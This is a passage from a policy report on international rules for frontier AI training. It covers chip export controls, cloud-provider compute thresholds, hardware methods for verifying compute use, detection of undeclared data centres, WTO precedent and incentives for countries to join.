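The better a model is, the more members lose by refusing it. If the best model for designing medicines came from a non-member country, members' drug companies would have to work without it while competitors outside the agreement used it. Member governments would then face pressure to make exceptions.

### Binding companies and cloud providers

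A member can require its own companies to follow the minimum rules abroad, whether or not the host country has joined. In January 2025 the United States issued a related rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It offered approved American and allied companies a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

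A quota of this kind would not be enough for a safety floor. If Tern had 100,000 chips, it could still put 25,000 of them in other countries. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the EU's threshold. Members would also have to apply the floor's duties to the training run itself.

Cloud providers can help enforce those duties because they already keep detailed records for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. It would not need to see the customer's data or code. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would take

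10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

to reach California's threshold, so a warning at the halfway point would come after about 35 million. The provider could then stop the job until the customer showed that a member's regulator had approved it.

The duties on cloud providers don't cover a developer that runs its own data centre or rents from a provider not bound by the minimum rules. If members' providers turned customers away, local providers could take the business, as foreign bank branches did in London. But local providers also need advanced chips, so denying them chips would make the duties more effective.

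A host government might also bar providers from sending customer information abroad. A provider subject to both conflicting laws would have to withdraw or break one of them.

### What members would need to check

Members need to know where the chips are and what the large clusters are used for. At present governments mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari examined the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to verify how much computing a developer had used.

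The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assessed several kinds of agreement using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres. It concluded that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, as most minimum rules would require, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The outlook for rules on AI weapons was much worse, because armed forces would have to reveal too much.

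Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The table gives the ratings that matter most for common minimum rules. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| What members want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Electricity use and heat images | Ready for rough detection |
| What a declared site contains | Inspection visits | Ready |
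| How much computing a customer rents | Cloud providers' billing records | Ready |
| Who the customer is | Identity and ownership checks | Near-term |
| Where a chip is | Timed signals between the chip and known servers | Near-term |
| Who holds each chip | A registry with an identifier for every chip | Near-term |
| Whether a cluster is training AI | Software that classifies its activity | Ready if the operator cooperates |
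| How much computing a run used | A counter built into each chip | Needs research and development |
| Whether a run followed agreed rules | Cryptographic records of the training | Needs research and development |

Timed signals can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server because nothing travels faster than light. If the chip answers within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the bill, calling such on-chip mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist, but the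 cost estimate does leave out the work of making the chips' part of the system secure.

Software that recognises training was 95% accurate in the research Ansari cites, but most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clusters are training large models and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of cluster. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20, but it would also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. Members could use the software to decide which sites inspectors should visit first, but they could not accuse a country on that evidence alone.

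The hardest task is to prove what happened during a run without exposing trade or military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in four steps:

1. While a model trains, equipment in the data centre records a short code for the data, software and parameters. The code does not reveal them, but different data would produce a different code.
2. The developer later sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
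3. Computers there work out the codes again. If they match, the developer has sent the real data.
4. The computers run the checks that both sides agreed on, and only the results leave the building.

The first step could use security features that some leading chips already have. Ansari reports that these features could not yet protect a job spread over many chips. Nvidia plans to extend them, but for now they cannot be used to attest a whole frontier run. The alternative is to add new equipment to the data centre's network.

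How soon this could be ready depends mainly on whether the equipment is built into AI chips or kept separate. Building new counters into the chips would take 18 months to four years, according to estimates Ansari cites, and another four years might pass before enough of the new chips were in use. By then, five and a half to eight years from the start, chipmaking may be less concentrated. Harack and colleagues think that separate network equipment could take as little as several months of focused work, partly because older factories could make it and each side could inspect it. They also say that nobody yet knows how costly or difficult it would be to install at scale, so their faster timetable depends on further research.

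Inspectors can already count the chips at a declared site, compare the count with electricity and billing records, and run the required tests on the finished model. This covers much of what they need to check under a minimum rule that requires notification and testing. A cap, however, requires proof that no run anywhere exceeded the limit, which present methods can't provide.

### Computing that nobody has declared

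Inspections of declared sites don't reveal sites that a country has left off its list. To find those, members would compare declarations with outside evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, trade records and intelligence. Harack and colleagues think these sources make an incomplete declaration harder to hide, but don't reliably show what a rival's computers are doing.

Members can also use gaps in chip records to decide where to ask questions. Suppose that factories have shipped 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. That leaves 100,000 chips missing, as many as Tern has. To rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs 32,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7%. Missing chips wouldn't prove a violation, because many would be broken or in small offices.

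Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are used. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to HeadTopics. Wong said that most of the rest go to other countries without entering Singapore.

Members don't need certainty to deter cheating. In Gan's example of two rival countries, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time was enough. Two independent methods that each had a 20% chance would together give

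1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

Those methods would have to work quickly, though, because a discovery that comes after the model is finished may be too late.

Members have only outside evidence about a country that doesn't join. They might learn that it has a new data centre drawing 500 megawatts, but not what the centre is computing or whether anyone has tested the result. Keeping chips out of the country would also reduce the amount of computing that members had to monitor without its help.

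### Trade law and retaliation

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to favour one country's products over another's, but allow exceptions, including some for health and national security. The closest precedent for refusing a product because of how it was made is a United States ban on importing shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape. In 1998 the organisation's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled that the United States had discriminated between exporting countries. The United States then negotiated more evenly with those countries and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised ban.

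Members would probably find it easier to defend following the same approach, offering talks to every holdout and accepting any model with equivalent safeguards, than banning all models from certain countries. The precedent is only a rough guide, because customers mostly use AI models as an online service, and countries' obligations on services depend largely on what each has promised for that sector.

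A legal measure can still provoke retaliation. China's foreign ministry called the November chip rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

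China could retaliate strongly by restricting rare earths again, or by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended a ban on those three exports until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. When Trump and Xi met that month, however, both tried to preserve their trade truce, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. China might object less to a rule it could satisfy by testing models than to one based on nationality, but its companies would still depend on foreign governments' approval.

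The chip rule also burdens third countries. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said he expected new projects to be delayed by months and lenders to hold back until they knew when chips would arrive. American-owned data centres in the five countries don't need the new country licence, but their local competitors do. The requirement on chip designers also affects Israeli companies, which can't qualify for the "authorized" category and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Members of a safety floor could avoid some resentment by basing exemptions on compliance instead of ownership, so that a Malaysian operator that met the standard got the same treatment as an American one.

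### Rewards for joining

Members can also offer holdouts something they want. The diffusion rule would have given 18 allies unlimited access to advanced chips. Most other countries would have had a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 49,000 H100s. A government that gave satisfactory security commitments could have received up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The doubled allocation would almost be enough for a cluster the size of Tern's. The rule was also meant to offer the most advanced American models to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

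BIS never enforced the diffusion rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the offer. The new rule keeps a weaker version of the idea. BIS will weigh the effectiveness of a country's export controls and how well its government cooperates when it considers licences for the five Southeast Asian and Brazilian destinations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United Arab Emirates gets better terms, since BIS presumes it will approve most licences there. In both cases the United States rewards control over where chips go rather than the safety of the models trained on them.

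Members of a safety floor could offer the same benefits to countries that adopted its testing and inspection rules. That would appeal most to countries with electricity and customers but no frontier developer, and less to China, which wants to make its own chips and would be wary of relying on American ones.

Members can reward a country by selling it chips, renting it computing or giving it access to a model. Rented computing and model access give the country a continuing reason to comply, because members can cut them off but can't easily take back chips the country has bought. However, relying on such access also leaves the country more dependent. Selling chips has another drawback, because each new large cluster is one more site to inspect.

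Governments would also need to believe that the offer will last. Passing a safety law and admitting inspectors take years, while the United States dropped the diffusion rule about four months after announcing it. Members could make the offer more credible by writing the terms of access into the agreement, with notice periods and a way to appeal, so that no single government could withdraw the offer.
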